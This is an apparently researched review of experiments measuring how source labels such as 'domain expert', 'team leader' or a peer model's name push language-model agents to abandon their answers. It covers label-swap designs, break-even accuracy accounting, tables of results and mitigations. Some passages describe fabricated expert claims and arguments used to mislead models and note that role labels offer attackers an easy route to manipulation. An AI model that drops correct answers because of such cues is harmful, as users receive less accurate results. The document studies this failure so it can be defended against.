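# How Source Labels Change Whom Language-Model Agents Defer To: Experts, Humans and Stronger Models

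## What a source label is and how its effect is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that runs inside a larger piece of software and receives messages from people or other models while it works on a task. Agents often work from one another's output. For example, one may draft an answer that another reviews before a coordinating agent settles the final version. The messages between them usually carry a source label, a few words about their origin such as "domain expert", "team leader", "human participant" or the name of a particular model. Researchers have begun to measure how much the label, apart from the message, changes the answer of the model that reads it.

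Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had a model answer a multiple-choice question, showed it six replies under ordinary first names, and had it answer again. One of the names could carry a rank, as in "Jack (team leader): I choose (C)." Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, used yes/no questions. One prompt contains a sentence about Burma nationalising the Central Bank of India's operations there in 1963, a question about whether that bank is nationalised, and the line "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The researchers invented Jack and the nine experts. Most experiments on the subject use simulated peers like these, where a peer is any other agent, real or invented, whose answer the model sees before giving its final answer. These experiments measure how a model responds to words in a prompt. A live colleague who could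 argue back over several rounds might have a different effect.

Outside the laboratory, labels enter prompts in several ways. A developer who builds a team of agents typically writes a role for each one, and the software puts the role's name before each of that agent's messages. Some systems attach the identifier of the model that wrote a message. Others give agents personas, meaning invented characters with a profession and a history. Anyone who can write into the conversation can also claim a credential there. None of these methods guarantees that a label is true. For example, a single model may play the security reviewer, the architect and the team leader, so the titles reflect no difference in ability. Qu and colleagues warn that role labels may also give an attacker an easy way to manipulate agents.

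### Swapping the label and nothing else

To isolate the effect of the words, an experimenter keeps the question and the message the same, changes only the label, and compares the answers. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, ran a version in which each step is easy to follow. They collected 1,989 yes/no questions from medicine, science and contract law, each with an excerpt that should settle the answer. A model answered every question once, and the researchers stored that first answer. They then put the same question and excerpt to the model again in three versions:

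- In the neutral version, the model reads only a request to reconsider the question carefully, using the excerpt.
- In the anonymous version, it also reads that "another assistant" answered the same question, and that this assistant gave the opposite of the model's own first answer.
- The expert version adds one sentence to the anonymous one, to the effect that the other assistant specialises in the field.

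The other assistant never gives a reason in this main test, a situation known as answer-only disagreement. A final answer that differs from the model's own first answer is a reversal. Tang and Lin compute three quantities from the reversal rates:

drift = P(reversal | neutral)

disagreement effect = P(reversal | anonymous) − P(reversal | neutral)

label effect = P(reversal | expert) − P(reversal | anonymous)

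For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the reversal rates were 13.1% in the neutral version, 18.1% in the anonymous one and 23.4% in the expert one. Drift accounts for more than half of the reversals under the expert label, and the disagreement and the label add about 5 points each. Since all three versions start from the same stored answer, Tang and Lin could also compare them question by question. Llama reversed its answer on 247 questions under the expert label but not in the anonymous version, and on 143 in the anonymous version but not under the expert label. The label effect is the net difference of 104 questions out of nearly 2,000.

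Qu and colleagues define the harmful revision rate as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate as the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. On questions with more than two options, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. When all six simulated peers in their study backed the same wrong option, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers changed to that option.

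The denominators in these rates are easy to misread. Some results are the share of all reversals that were harmful, which tends to be high for accurate models. If a model is right 87% of the time and reverses its answers at random, 87% of its reversals will be harmful. Revision raises overall accuracy only if the model revises wrong answers sufficiently more often than correct ones. The break-even ratio is how many times more often it must do so for accuracy to stay the same.

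Conformity means adopting the answer that peers gave. In Tang and Lin's design, it is the same as reversal, because the peer always opposes the model and only two answers are possible. Bajaj and Tiganj never show the model a first answer of its own. They count how often its single answer matches the peers' answer, so they need a separate run without peers for comparison. Their models scored about 88% on the yes/no dataset BoolQ with no peers in the prompt. A model that ignored peers would therefore "conform" about 88% of the time when the peers were right and 12% of the time when they were wrong, so only departures from those rates count as peer influence.

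### The 1951 version

The label swap is much older than language models. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles on controversies of the time, each with the name of an author or periodical at the end. One article discussed whether it was yet possible to build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read it under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students filled in an opinion questionnaire five days before reading the articles and another immediately after.

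Across the four topics, opinion moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was distrusted. Students learned the facts in the articles about equally well from either source, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a quiz. Four weeks later the gap in agreement had almost disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought that by then the students no longer connected the content with its source. A model has the label in its context when it answers, so the experiments on models correspond to the immediate test.

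Hovland and Weiss compared trusted names with distrusted ones, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had raised agreement or *Pravda*'s had lowered it. In a footnote, they called on future researchers to establish a neutral baseline. The anonymous condition in the experiments on models provides that baseline.

Later psychologists sorted sources by more than trustworthiness. In 1959 French and Raven distinguished several kinds of social power, including legitimate power (which comes with a position), expert power, and referent power (which comes from others identifying with the person). Qu and colleagues cite them as a basis for their design. Under this scheme, "team leader" and "domain expert" are different kinds of label, because a leader need not know anything about the question.

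Researchers came to study this question in language models partly through automated grading, where developers use one model to judge other models' answers. Tang and Lin credit Chen and colleagues in 2024, and Ye and colleagues soon after, with reporting that authority cues bias such judges. Unlike a judge, the agent in a label-swap experiment usually has an answer of its own to keep or give up.

### What the controls are for

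The neutral version is needed to account for drift. Tang and Lin ran their main test at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in each answer, so a model can contradict itself by chance. Qu and colleagues removed the sampling randomness and still found that models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers merely expressed uncertainty. A study that compared only the first answer with the answer after an expert's objection would count all such changes as deference to the expert.

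A label also lengthens the prompt, and added words can change an answer whatever they mean. Tang and Lin padded the shorter prompts with filler instructions, but the amount of filler then differed between versions. So they also wrote a control sentence about as long as the expert one, with no mention of competence, which described an assistant "queried in a separate session earlier today". In these runs, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reversed 3.0% of its answers under anonymous disagreement, 4.4% with the irrelevant sentence and 7.4% with the expert sentence. The newer GPT-5.6-terra reversed 6.8%, 10.0% and 13.6%. Taken at face value, between a third and a half of the apparent label effect comes from including any description of the source. But the difference between the anonymous and irrelevant versions is a net seven or eight answers in each model, so it may be noise. The difference between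 the irrelevant and expert sentences was statistically significant for both models, though barely so for GPT-5.6-terra.

Their cleanest comparison drops the filler and gives both sources the same written argument, so the two prompts differ in one sentence. But the stored first answer no longer appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, so the comparison measures something closer to a fresh decision made after seeing a labelled opinion than to the revision of an answer the model just gave.

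The baseline's wording matters as much as its length. Tang and Lin found that GPT-4o-mini reversed 3.0 points less often for a source with "no special expertise" in the field than for the source with the irrelevant description. The phrase acts as a warning, so measuring the expert label against it would exaggerate the label's effect, the same problem as with *Pravda*.

Studies also differ in how often the peer is right. Tang and Lin's other assistant always contradicts the model, so it is wrong whenever the model was right. Their five main models were right on 83% to 90% of first answers, so the supposed specialist was wrong on the same share of questions. This design is good for putting pressure on correct answers, but a model that followed the specialist more readily would lose accuracy unless it was very selective about when to do so. Bajaj and Tiganj instead randomized whether the peers'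 answer to each question was correct, with probability one half under every label. Experts, friends and other language models were therefore equally reliable, and any difference in how often the model followed them had to come from the label.

The model cannot know about the coin. Outside the experiment, an expert is usually more reliable than a friend, and Tang and Lin concede that a label carrying information about reliability can rationally change a Bayesian reader's beliefs (a Bayesian reader is someone who updates in proportion to the evidence). A label effect measures sensitivity to the label, and calling it a mistake requires further evidence about the source.

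Hovland and Weiss also checked that their readers saw the sources as intended, by asking for trust ratings beforehand. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) made a similar check on models. They gave models two sources that contradicted each other, one with a better track record, then exchanged the track records and left the rest of the scenario unchanged. In separate requests, they asked which source had been more reliable. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet exchanging the records had no net effect on its choices between the two. GPT-6 Sol, from OpenAI, identified the better source every time, and its choices switched completely when the records were exchanged. A null result in a label experiment can thus mean either that the model missed the label or that it registered the label and gave it no weight, and a direct question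 is needed to tell which.

### Majorities, arguments and the user

The pull of a majority is one of three influences on a model's answer that are easy to confuse with the label effect. A line saying that nine domain experts gave the same answer contains both a credential and a unanimous crowd, so Bajaj and Tiganj measure the credential's effect by comparing that line with one about nine friends or nine language models giving the same answer. Qu and colleagues separated the two influences by varying them independently. When peers were split between right and wrong answers, models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. Adding an authority label to one peer raised that to 20.6%, while making all six peers agree on a wrong answer, with no label, raised it to 62.9%.

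Another of their tests does not separate the effect of authority labels from that of the majority. They increased the number of peers with authority labels from one to five out of six, with the unlabelled peers always taking the other side, and revision toward the labelled answer rose by about 30 points. But this also turned the labelled answer from a minority view into the majority view, and they did not test the same splits without labels. Much of the increase is probably due to the majority.

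A real specialist also tends to give better reasons than a stranger, so when agents follow the specialist, either the title or the reasoning could be the cause. Experiments can separate the two by having the source disagree with only an answer, or by supplying identical arguments under both labels. These controls are necessary because an argument can greatly change how often a model reverses its answers. Llama-3.3-70B reversed 7.9% of its answers when an expert merely disagreed, and 43.4% when the expert gave a two-sentence rationale that another model had been asked to write. The filler also changed between those two runs, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the argument's effect.

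The last is sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with the user's stated beliefs at the expense of the truth. Bajaj and Tiganj distinguish it from conformity to a group, since the model serves the user, while a peer is a third party. The distinction is less clear in their prompts and in Tang and Lin's, because the user reports the peer's answer ("I asked another assistant...") and the report could serve as a hint that the user wants a different reply. Subtracting the anonymous condition removes most of this problem, because the user relays the disagreement there in the same way. But a user who mentions a credential may still seem to endorse it.

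This doesn't explain why a label would work. Social psychologists distinguish informational from normative influence, and the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives everyday examples of each. Passengers who follow the crowd to the baggage carousel are under informational influence, because they treat other people as evidence about where the bags are. This kind of influence usually changes what people privately believe. Someone who starts smoking to belong to a group is under normative influence. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that most earlier investigators had grouped such influences together as "group" influence.

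Bajaj and Tiganj doubt that normative influence applies to a model, which faces no embarrassment or penalty for standing alone. They read their results as a learned habit of treating the word "expert" as strong evidence, or of complying when the context signals that deference is appropriate. Their behavioural data can't separate those two readings, and the second is fairly close to normative influence. Qu and colleagues provide limited evidence on this question. They asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and models that revised their answers in front of a unanimous group reported slightly less confidence than models that did so in front of a divided one. In a person, going along with the group while feeling less sure would suggest compliance more than conviction. The inference is weaker for a model, since nobody has shown that these self-reported scores track how likely it is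 to be right.

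## Expert labels on a disagreeing peer

The expert label in Tang and Lin's audit is a single sentence, "This assistant is specialized in", completed with the field of the question. It claims only competence. The source is still an assistant, and Bajaj and Tiganj found that models follow human experts more readily than they follow other models. The label also gives the source no official role, such as the team leader in the prompts of Qu and colleagues. A model that reads the label may give up its own answer more often, but whether its accuracy suffers depends on which answers it gives up, so Tang and Lin measure the label's effects on reversal and accuracy separately.

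Of the 1,989 items, 890 came from PubMedQA, which pairs biomedical questions with the research abstracts that answer them. Another 299 came from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and 800 came from ContractNLI, which pairs statements about a contract with the contract's text. Tang and Lin discarded every item whose official answer was "maybe" or neutral. This left only two possible answers, so each reversal either makes a correct answer wrong or corrects a wrong one.

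The main run tested two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and three proprietary models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Later control experiments used a separate pool of 500 questions and added newer models.

### When revising an answer pays

Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, h the share of those correct answers that the model reverses, and b the share of its wrong answers that it reverses. A fraction 1 − a of the answers start out wrong, and reversing them gains (1 − a)b. A fraction a start out right, and reversing them loses ah. So

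accuracy change = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive when (1 − a)b is larger than ah. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)h gives the condition for revision to raise accuracy:

b / h > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is 1 for a model with 50% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy reverses 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones. It reverses wrong answers at twice the rate of correct ones, but its accuracy still falls by 7 points.

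In Tang and Lin's worked example, from a run in which the expert also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini first answered 224 of 244 questions correctly (91.8%). It then corrected 14 of its 20 wrong answers (70.0%) and reversed 62 of its correct ones (27.7%), so its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. To break even, it would have had to reverse wrong answers at 11.2 times the rate of correct ones, but it did so at 2.5 times the rate.

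Even if GPT-4o-mini had corrected all 20 of its mistakes, it would still have ended with 42 fewer correct answers than it started with. Since b can't exceed 1, revision can only help when h is below (1 − a)/a, which is about 9% here. For an accurate model, how often it abandons correct answers matters far more than how often it fixes wrong ones.

The same accounting applies when no peer is present. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to reconsider their own answers without any new information. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose team exchanged two sources' track records.) Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on the yes/no dataset BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points because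 only 17.4% of its first answers were right and its break-even ratio was about 0.2. With more than two options, b must count only the wrong answers that become correct, as Zhang defines it.

Net accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of one model discuss multiple-choice questions. In one GLM-4.6 panel, accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5% over 200 questions, but the discussion had overturned 6 of 152 correct majorities and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones. The paper uses the term "break-even ratio" differently, to mean how much worse a lost correct answer must count than a missed correction before it is worth stopping a debate. Across the main set of debates, holding every panel to its opening majority would have prevented 251 losses but also 804 corrections, so never revising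 can lower accuracy.

### Accuracy under expert disagreement

All five models in Tang and Lin's main run lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points, when a supposed specialist contradicted them with a bare answer.

| Model | First answers correct | Correct answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio reached | Break-even ratio | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
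| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |

Every model was more likely to reverse its wrong answers than its correct ones, so none reversed answers entirely at random. Claude Sonnet 4 came close, with 83.9% of its reversals harmful, against the 85.3% expected by chance at its accuracy. The two small open models did better than the proprietary ones because they were much more likely to drop wrong answers.

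The published rates allow a rough split of the loss into drift (from reconsidering with no peer in the prompt), disagreement from an anonymous peer, and the expert label. GPT-4o-mini loses about 1.4 points to drift, about 4.4 more to disagreement and the remaining 5.2 to the label. Claude Sonnet 4 loses about 4 points to drift and 12 more to disagreement, and the label changes almost nothing, so stripping every title from a pipeline built on that model would barely reduce the loss.

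Llama-3.1-8B was the only main model that gained accuracy from a peer's disagreement. When the peer was anonymous, the model reversed 57.7% of its wrong answers and 10.1% of its correct ones. That ratio of 5.7 is above the break-even ratio of 4.9 and implies a gain of about 1.4 points. When the peer was labeled an expert, the ratio fell to 4.0 and the model lost accuracy.

### What the label itself added

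The label's own effect on accuracy is the difference between the expert and anonymous versions. With subscripts for the two versions, and since both start from the same first answers,

label effect on accuracy = (1 − a)(b_expert − b_anonymous) − a(h_expert − h_anonymous)

Extra reversals therefore improve accuracy if enough of them change answers that were wrong. Tang and Lin found that the label increased reversals in four of the five models, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4.

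The expert label raised GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate by 6.9 points and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both reversed about 5 points more often with the label, but Llama's accuracy fell 3.8 points, while Mistral's fell 0.9, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. The accuracy results differ because the label raised Mistral's reversal of wrong answers by nearly 17 points, from 48.8% to 65.6%, and Llama's by only about 4. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 2.6 points more often, with no detectable change in accuracy.

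Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that reversed less often when the peer was a specialist, by 1.9 points, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher than under anonymous disagreement. Tang and Lin suggest that mentioning a specialism may prompt the model to reread the excerpt, but they did not test this.

These averages also depend on the subject. The label increases Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate by 2.6 points overall, but without the law questions it lowers the rate by 2.5 points and raises accuracy by 3.5 points. The 800 law questions come from only 76 contracts, so this model's average effect depends on a fairly narrow set of documents. The effects on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B persist without the law questions.

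For the two open models, Tang and Lin also measured how strongly each model favoured "Yes" over "No" by comparing the scores it assigned to each. Llama-3.1-8B's scores moved toward the peer's answer by 0.17 natural-log units in the neutral version, 1.15 under anonymous disagreement and 1.68 under the expert label. Mistral's moved by 0.21, 3.59 and 5.40. In 63% of Llama's reversals under the expert label, the model still favoured its original answer, but by a smaller margin, and the random draw that picks each word produced the other one.

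### The same argument from both sources

To compare the two sources when both give the same argument, Tang and Lin had GPT-4o-mini write a short argument for each possible answer to each question, based on the same excerpt. At first, the model often drifted back to the right answer when it was supposed to defend a wrong one, so Tang and Lin rewrote the instructions and allowed up to four tries. In the end, 998 of 1,000 arguments defended the assigned answer.

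In this test, the cleanest in the paper, the label still raised the reversal rate, by 4.8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell by 4.8, 3.2 and 2.8 points respectively, though only GPT-4o-mini's loss is clearly distinguishable from zero. Each model answered only 249 questions, so the increases amount to a net 11 to 14 extra reversals per model.

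Four newer models showed the same tendency more weakly. Under the label, the reversal rate rose by 2.0 points for GPT-5.6-terra, 1.2 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and 2.4 each for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. None of these increases is significant on its own, but the pooled effect is 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3. The label probably does affect these models when the arguments are equal, but less than half as much as it affects the older three.

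These prompts don't show the model its first answer, which probably affects how often it changes that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it that another model disagreed. Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time when it couldn't. The cleanest test may therefore overstate how often a model would abandon an answer it can still see. The difference between the labels may be more reliable, since Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, whether or not it could see its first answer.

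A medical experiment suggests that a good argument outweighs a title. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, attributed diagnoses to human clinicians, not peer models, on 308 multiple-choice cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o switched to a clinician's differing answer 2.0% of the time for a medical student and 12.8% for a domain specialist, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 3.5% to 14.4%. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus moved much less. (*Trust Me, I’m an Expert* (2026) likewise varies an endorser's expertise by degrees.)

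In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of a claim of professional authority and a supporting argument, separately and together. GPT-4o gave up 1.2% of its correct answers with neither cue, 3.8% with the authority claim alone, 31.2% with a fabricated argument alone, and 38.7% with both. Valid arguments had a larger effect on wrong answers, raising the share corrected from 19.6% with neither cue to 93.5% with the argument alone.

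On these figures, revision would raise GPT-4o's accuracy in all four conditions. The model was initially right on 216 of the 308 cases, so its break-even ratio was about 2.3, and its lowest ratio in any condition was about 2.5. This calculation assumes that the clinician is right whenever the model is wrong, which Tang and Lin's yes/no design also guarantees.

### Newer models and bare answers

When the peer gives only an answer, the newer models differ widely. GPT-5.6-terra behaved much like GPT-4o-mini in Tang and Lin's 250-question test. The expert label raised its reversal rate by 6.8 points. It reversed its answer on 17 questions only under the expert label, and on none only under anonymous disagreement. Its accuracy fell by 8.8 points under expert disagreement, compared with 4.8 for Grok 4.5 and 2.7 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, neither of which showed a significant label effect.

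Of the nine models, only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its break-even ratio, scoring 11.0 against 8.3. That result rests on seven reversals in 249 questions, of which four were corrections and three were mistakes. One more mistake would have erased the gain. The firmer finding is that the model reversed only 2.8% of its answers under the expert label, the same share as when it was simply asked to think again.

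Arguments also had less effect on these four models. In the older models, adding an argument to an expert's answer raised reversal by 12.7 to 35.6 points. In the newer ones, no increase was significant, and GPT-5.6-terra reversed slightly less often with an argument added. Tang and Lin tested the two groups at different times with different prompts and do not rank them against each other, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

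### Caveats, track records and agreement

Small additions to the label changed its effect. In one version, Tang and Lin added "but they may be wrong" to the expert description. In another, they added that the assistant had answered similar questions correctly before. The table gives the percentage of answers each model reversed.

| Model | Anonymous | Expert who may be wrong | Expert | Expert with track record |
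|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.8 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

Reversal rates rise from left to right across the three expert columns for every model. The caveat lowered reversal significantly in four of the five models, and in all but GPT-5.6-terra it brought the rate below that for an anonymous peer. This is strange if the label works as evidence of competence, because an anonymous assistant may also be wrong and is not described as a specialist. The track record raised reversal significantly only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. In all of these versions the peer opposed the model's first answer, so its stated reliability was unrelated to its actual reliability on these questions.

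Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect from a more detailed record. GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer 5.8% of the time when told that the physician had diagnosed six of nine cases correctly, and 18.8% of the time when told the physician had been right in all nine. But the nine-out-of-nine prompt also included the claim that the model had been wrong in every case, so some of the increase may come from that claim rather than the physician's record.

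A label might also make a model more deferential in general, including toward a peer that agrees with it. To test this, Tang and Lin had the peer repeat the model's own first answer. Deferring to that peer means keeping the answer, so general deference should lower reversal when the peer agrees by about as much as it raises reversal when the peer disagrees. Llama-3.1-8B roughly fits this pattern. The label raised its reversal by 8.0 points when the peer disagreed and lowered it by 10.2 points when the peer agreed.

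The expert label clearly had more effect when the peer disagreed only for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. It raised GPT-4o-mini's reversals by 4.4 points under disagreement and made no difference under agreement. This may partly be a floor effect, because a model that rarely abandons an answer its peer has confirmed has few reversals for a label to prevent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the label instead mostly made the model keep answers that the peer had confirmed.

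### The evidence gate

Because every question comes with an excerpt, one remedy is to tell the model to trust the excerpt over the peer's title. Tang and Lin's evidence gate is a short paragraph instructing the model to check the excerpt before revising its answer. It includes the sentence "Revise only if the excerpt supports the change."

It worked well against bare answers. Across GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number of correct answers lost under the expert label fell from 171 to 76, while corrections rose from 39 to 45. The models became more selective as well as more resistant to the peer, as the break-even ratio requires, but they still lost more answers than they corrected.

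The gate helped much less once the expert gave an argument. In the test without filler, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up 24.7% of its correct answers without the gate and 20.2% with it. GPT-4o-mini went from 28.1% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor any of the four newer models changed significantly. The two models that improved kept correcting their mistakes at the same rate or a little higher, but these rates are based on only 26 and 21 wrong first answers.

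A likely reason is that the arguments refer to the excerpt. When the model checks whether the excerpt supports a change, the prompt already contains two sentences arguing that it does. To apply the gate, the model must then tell a good reading of the text from a plausible bad one, which is the original task again.

In other runs, with padded prompts, the gate failed in different ways. It reduced the two Llama models' corrections by more points than their harmful reversals, so they became more conservative but not more selective. When the expert gave an argument, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its answers 8.5% of the time with the gate and 3.6% without it. An instruction about when to revise may also remind a model that rarely changes its answers that it can.

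### Limits of the audit

The yes/no format makes the accounting exact, but the peer always disagrees, whereas a real specialist would often agree with the model and would sometimes share its mistakes. Open-ended answers can also be partly right, and the formula cannot represent an answer that improves in one respect and worsens in another. Tang and Lin list open-ended answers, longer exchanges and newly arriving evidence as untested extensions.

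Filler in the main run's prompts may account for part of its label effects, and the test without filler has a much smaller sample. GPT-4o-mini reversed 18.4% of its answers under the expert label in the main run and 7.4% in the control experiments, which used different prompts and questions with a more even mix of yes and no answers. The mix matters because in the main run the model gave up 26.7% of its "yes" answers under the label but only 5.3% of its "no" answers. The absolute rates are therefore specific to the questions and prompts used.

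Tang and Lin describe the control tests as exploratory and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The strongest results, such as GPT-4o-mini's label effect in the main run, would survive any reasonable correction, but several others would not, including the comparison of GPT-5.6-terra's expert label with an irrelevant description (p = 0.049). The intervals account for which questions were sampled, but not for how much a model's answers would vary if the experiment were run again.

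Finally, developers can change or withdraw their proprietary models. Gemini 2.0 Flash appears in the main run and Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of the controls, so no single Gemini model has a complete set of results. In July, Tang and Lin retested GPT-4o-mini on 224 medical questions they had first run in January. The reversal rate under anonymous disagreement was 15.2% both times, while the rate under the expert label fell from 25.9% to 24.1%. They did not run this check on the other models.

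## Ranks and roles given to agents in a discussion

Tang and Lin's expert label describes only competence, whereas the titles in Qu and colleagues' prompts mostly describe rank. Those titles came from a pool of five: team leader, research director, department head, principal investigator and senior expert. Only "senior expert" explicitly refers to expertise, and the results combine all five titles, so they can't show whether rank and expertise have different effects.

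The study covered 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, science exams and questions about common misconceptions. It used four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### One title among six peers

When peers were split, three of the six gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table shows the revision rate (in percent) when no peer had a title and, in brackets, the change in percentage points when one peer was given a title.

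| Model | Harmful, peers split | Harmful, all peers wrong | Beneficial, peers split | Beneficial, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 (+2.7) | 95.5 (+1.3) | 55.6 (−8.0) | 98.2 (+1.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 (+3.9) | 61.3 (+2.7) | 24.4 (−1.1) | 39.9 (−0.9) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 (+5.7) | 18.4 (no change) | 3.2 (no change) | 5.0 (−0.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 (+7.5) | 79.6 (+5.6) | 44.0 (−0.4) | 59.0 (+8.7) |
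| All four | 15.6 (+5.0) | 62.9 (+2.1) | 32.7 (−2.3) | 51.5 (+2.5) |

With split peers, the title made models abandon more correct answers and fix fewer wrong ones. Both changes lower accuracy, so the break-even ratio doesn't matter here. The drop is between 2.3 and 5.0 points whatever the share of correct first answers, and it is largest for the most accurate models.

Unanimity among peers matters far more than a title. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 4.1% of its correct answers when its peers were split and 95.5% when all six backed the same wrong option, so adding a title could make little difference. Gemma-2-9B barely responded to either cue. Llama-3.1-8B did not always follow a unanimous group, and giving one member of the group a title increased both the model's harmful and beneficial revisions.

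Qu and colleagues emphasise that unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 19. They suggest that bare answers may be enough to create doubt but not to teach, and that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Part of the difference also comes from their baseline, in which the peers are split and the right answer already has three votes. Unanimity adds three more votes to the right answer, but takes a wrong option from one vote to six.

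Raising the number of titled peers from one to five increased how often models switched to those peers' answer by 30 points when the peers were right and 28 points when they were wrong, so the titles did not help models tell good advice from bad. The increase may come more from the number of peers than from their titles, and the models' self-rated confidence is consistent with this. When a model was right and one titled peer agreed with it against five untitled ones, its confidence fell by 0.59 on a ten-point scale. It fell by 0.04 when five titled peers agreed with it and one untitled peer disagreed.

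### Asking the model to think again

Qu and colleagues also tried two common prompting techniques. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out brief reasoning before each answer. With reflection, it gives its second answer as usual, then answers once more after being asked to consider the whole conversation.

With six wrong peers, chain-of-thought cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%, and reflection cut it to 41.2%. But both also cut beneficial revision with six right peers, from 52.7% to 32.5% for chain-of-thought and 33.4% for reflection. These figures average the runs with and without a title. Chain-of-thought may reduce beneficial revision because the model's first reasoning stays in the conversation. When every peer was right, models that started out wrong kept their original answer 50.3% of the time with chain-of-thought and 27.4% without it.

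In the runs without titles, reflection returned models to their first answer after 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on how often a unanimous group is wrong. Given the two rates above, if such groups were right half the time, reflection would help any model with more than about 46% of its first answers correct. If they were right nine times in ten, the model would need about 88% of its first answers to be correct.

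### Titles in a live conversation

All of these peers exist only as text in a prompt. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, instead had two agents talk to each other for 12 turns. They used ChatEval, a framework in which agents discuss two pieces of writing and decide which is better. They chose this task because it has no official answer, so the agents couldn't agree simply because both had found it.

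One agent, called "General Public", always spoke first. The other had one of nine titles, which Choi and colleagues sorted using French and Raven's categories:

- Legitimate power (from a position): Judge, Foreman, Management.
- Referent power (from respect or identification): Supervisor, Leader, Mentor.
- Expert power (from knowledge): Specialist, Expert, Attorney.

The sorting is debatable in places. For example, a foreman and a supervisor do much the same job but are in different categories. Only the title changed from prompt to prompt.

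At set points, each agent scored both texts out of ten, and those scores stayed out of the conversation. The text with the higher score counted as the agent's choice, and a tie counted as neutral. Choi and colleagues took the titled agent's choice at turn 2, after its first message, as a fixed reference. They then defined

A_t = share of items on which General Public's choice at turn t matches the reference

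They also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It equals (A_t − C) / (1 − C), where A_t is the agreement at turn t and C is the agreement expected by chance. General Public makes its turn-1 choice before the other agent has spoken, so they treated any later rise above A_1 as authority bias. With GPT-4o and the title "Expert", for instance, agreement on the FairEval dataset rose from 70.0% at turn 1 to 76.3% at turn 4, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Agreement changed little after turn 4.

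The next table averages the published agreement rates within each category and gives the rise from turn 1 to turn 4, in points.

| Model and dataset | Legitimate | Referent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
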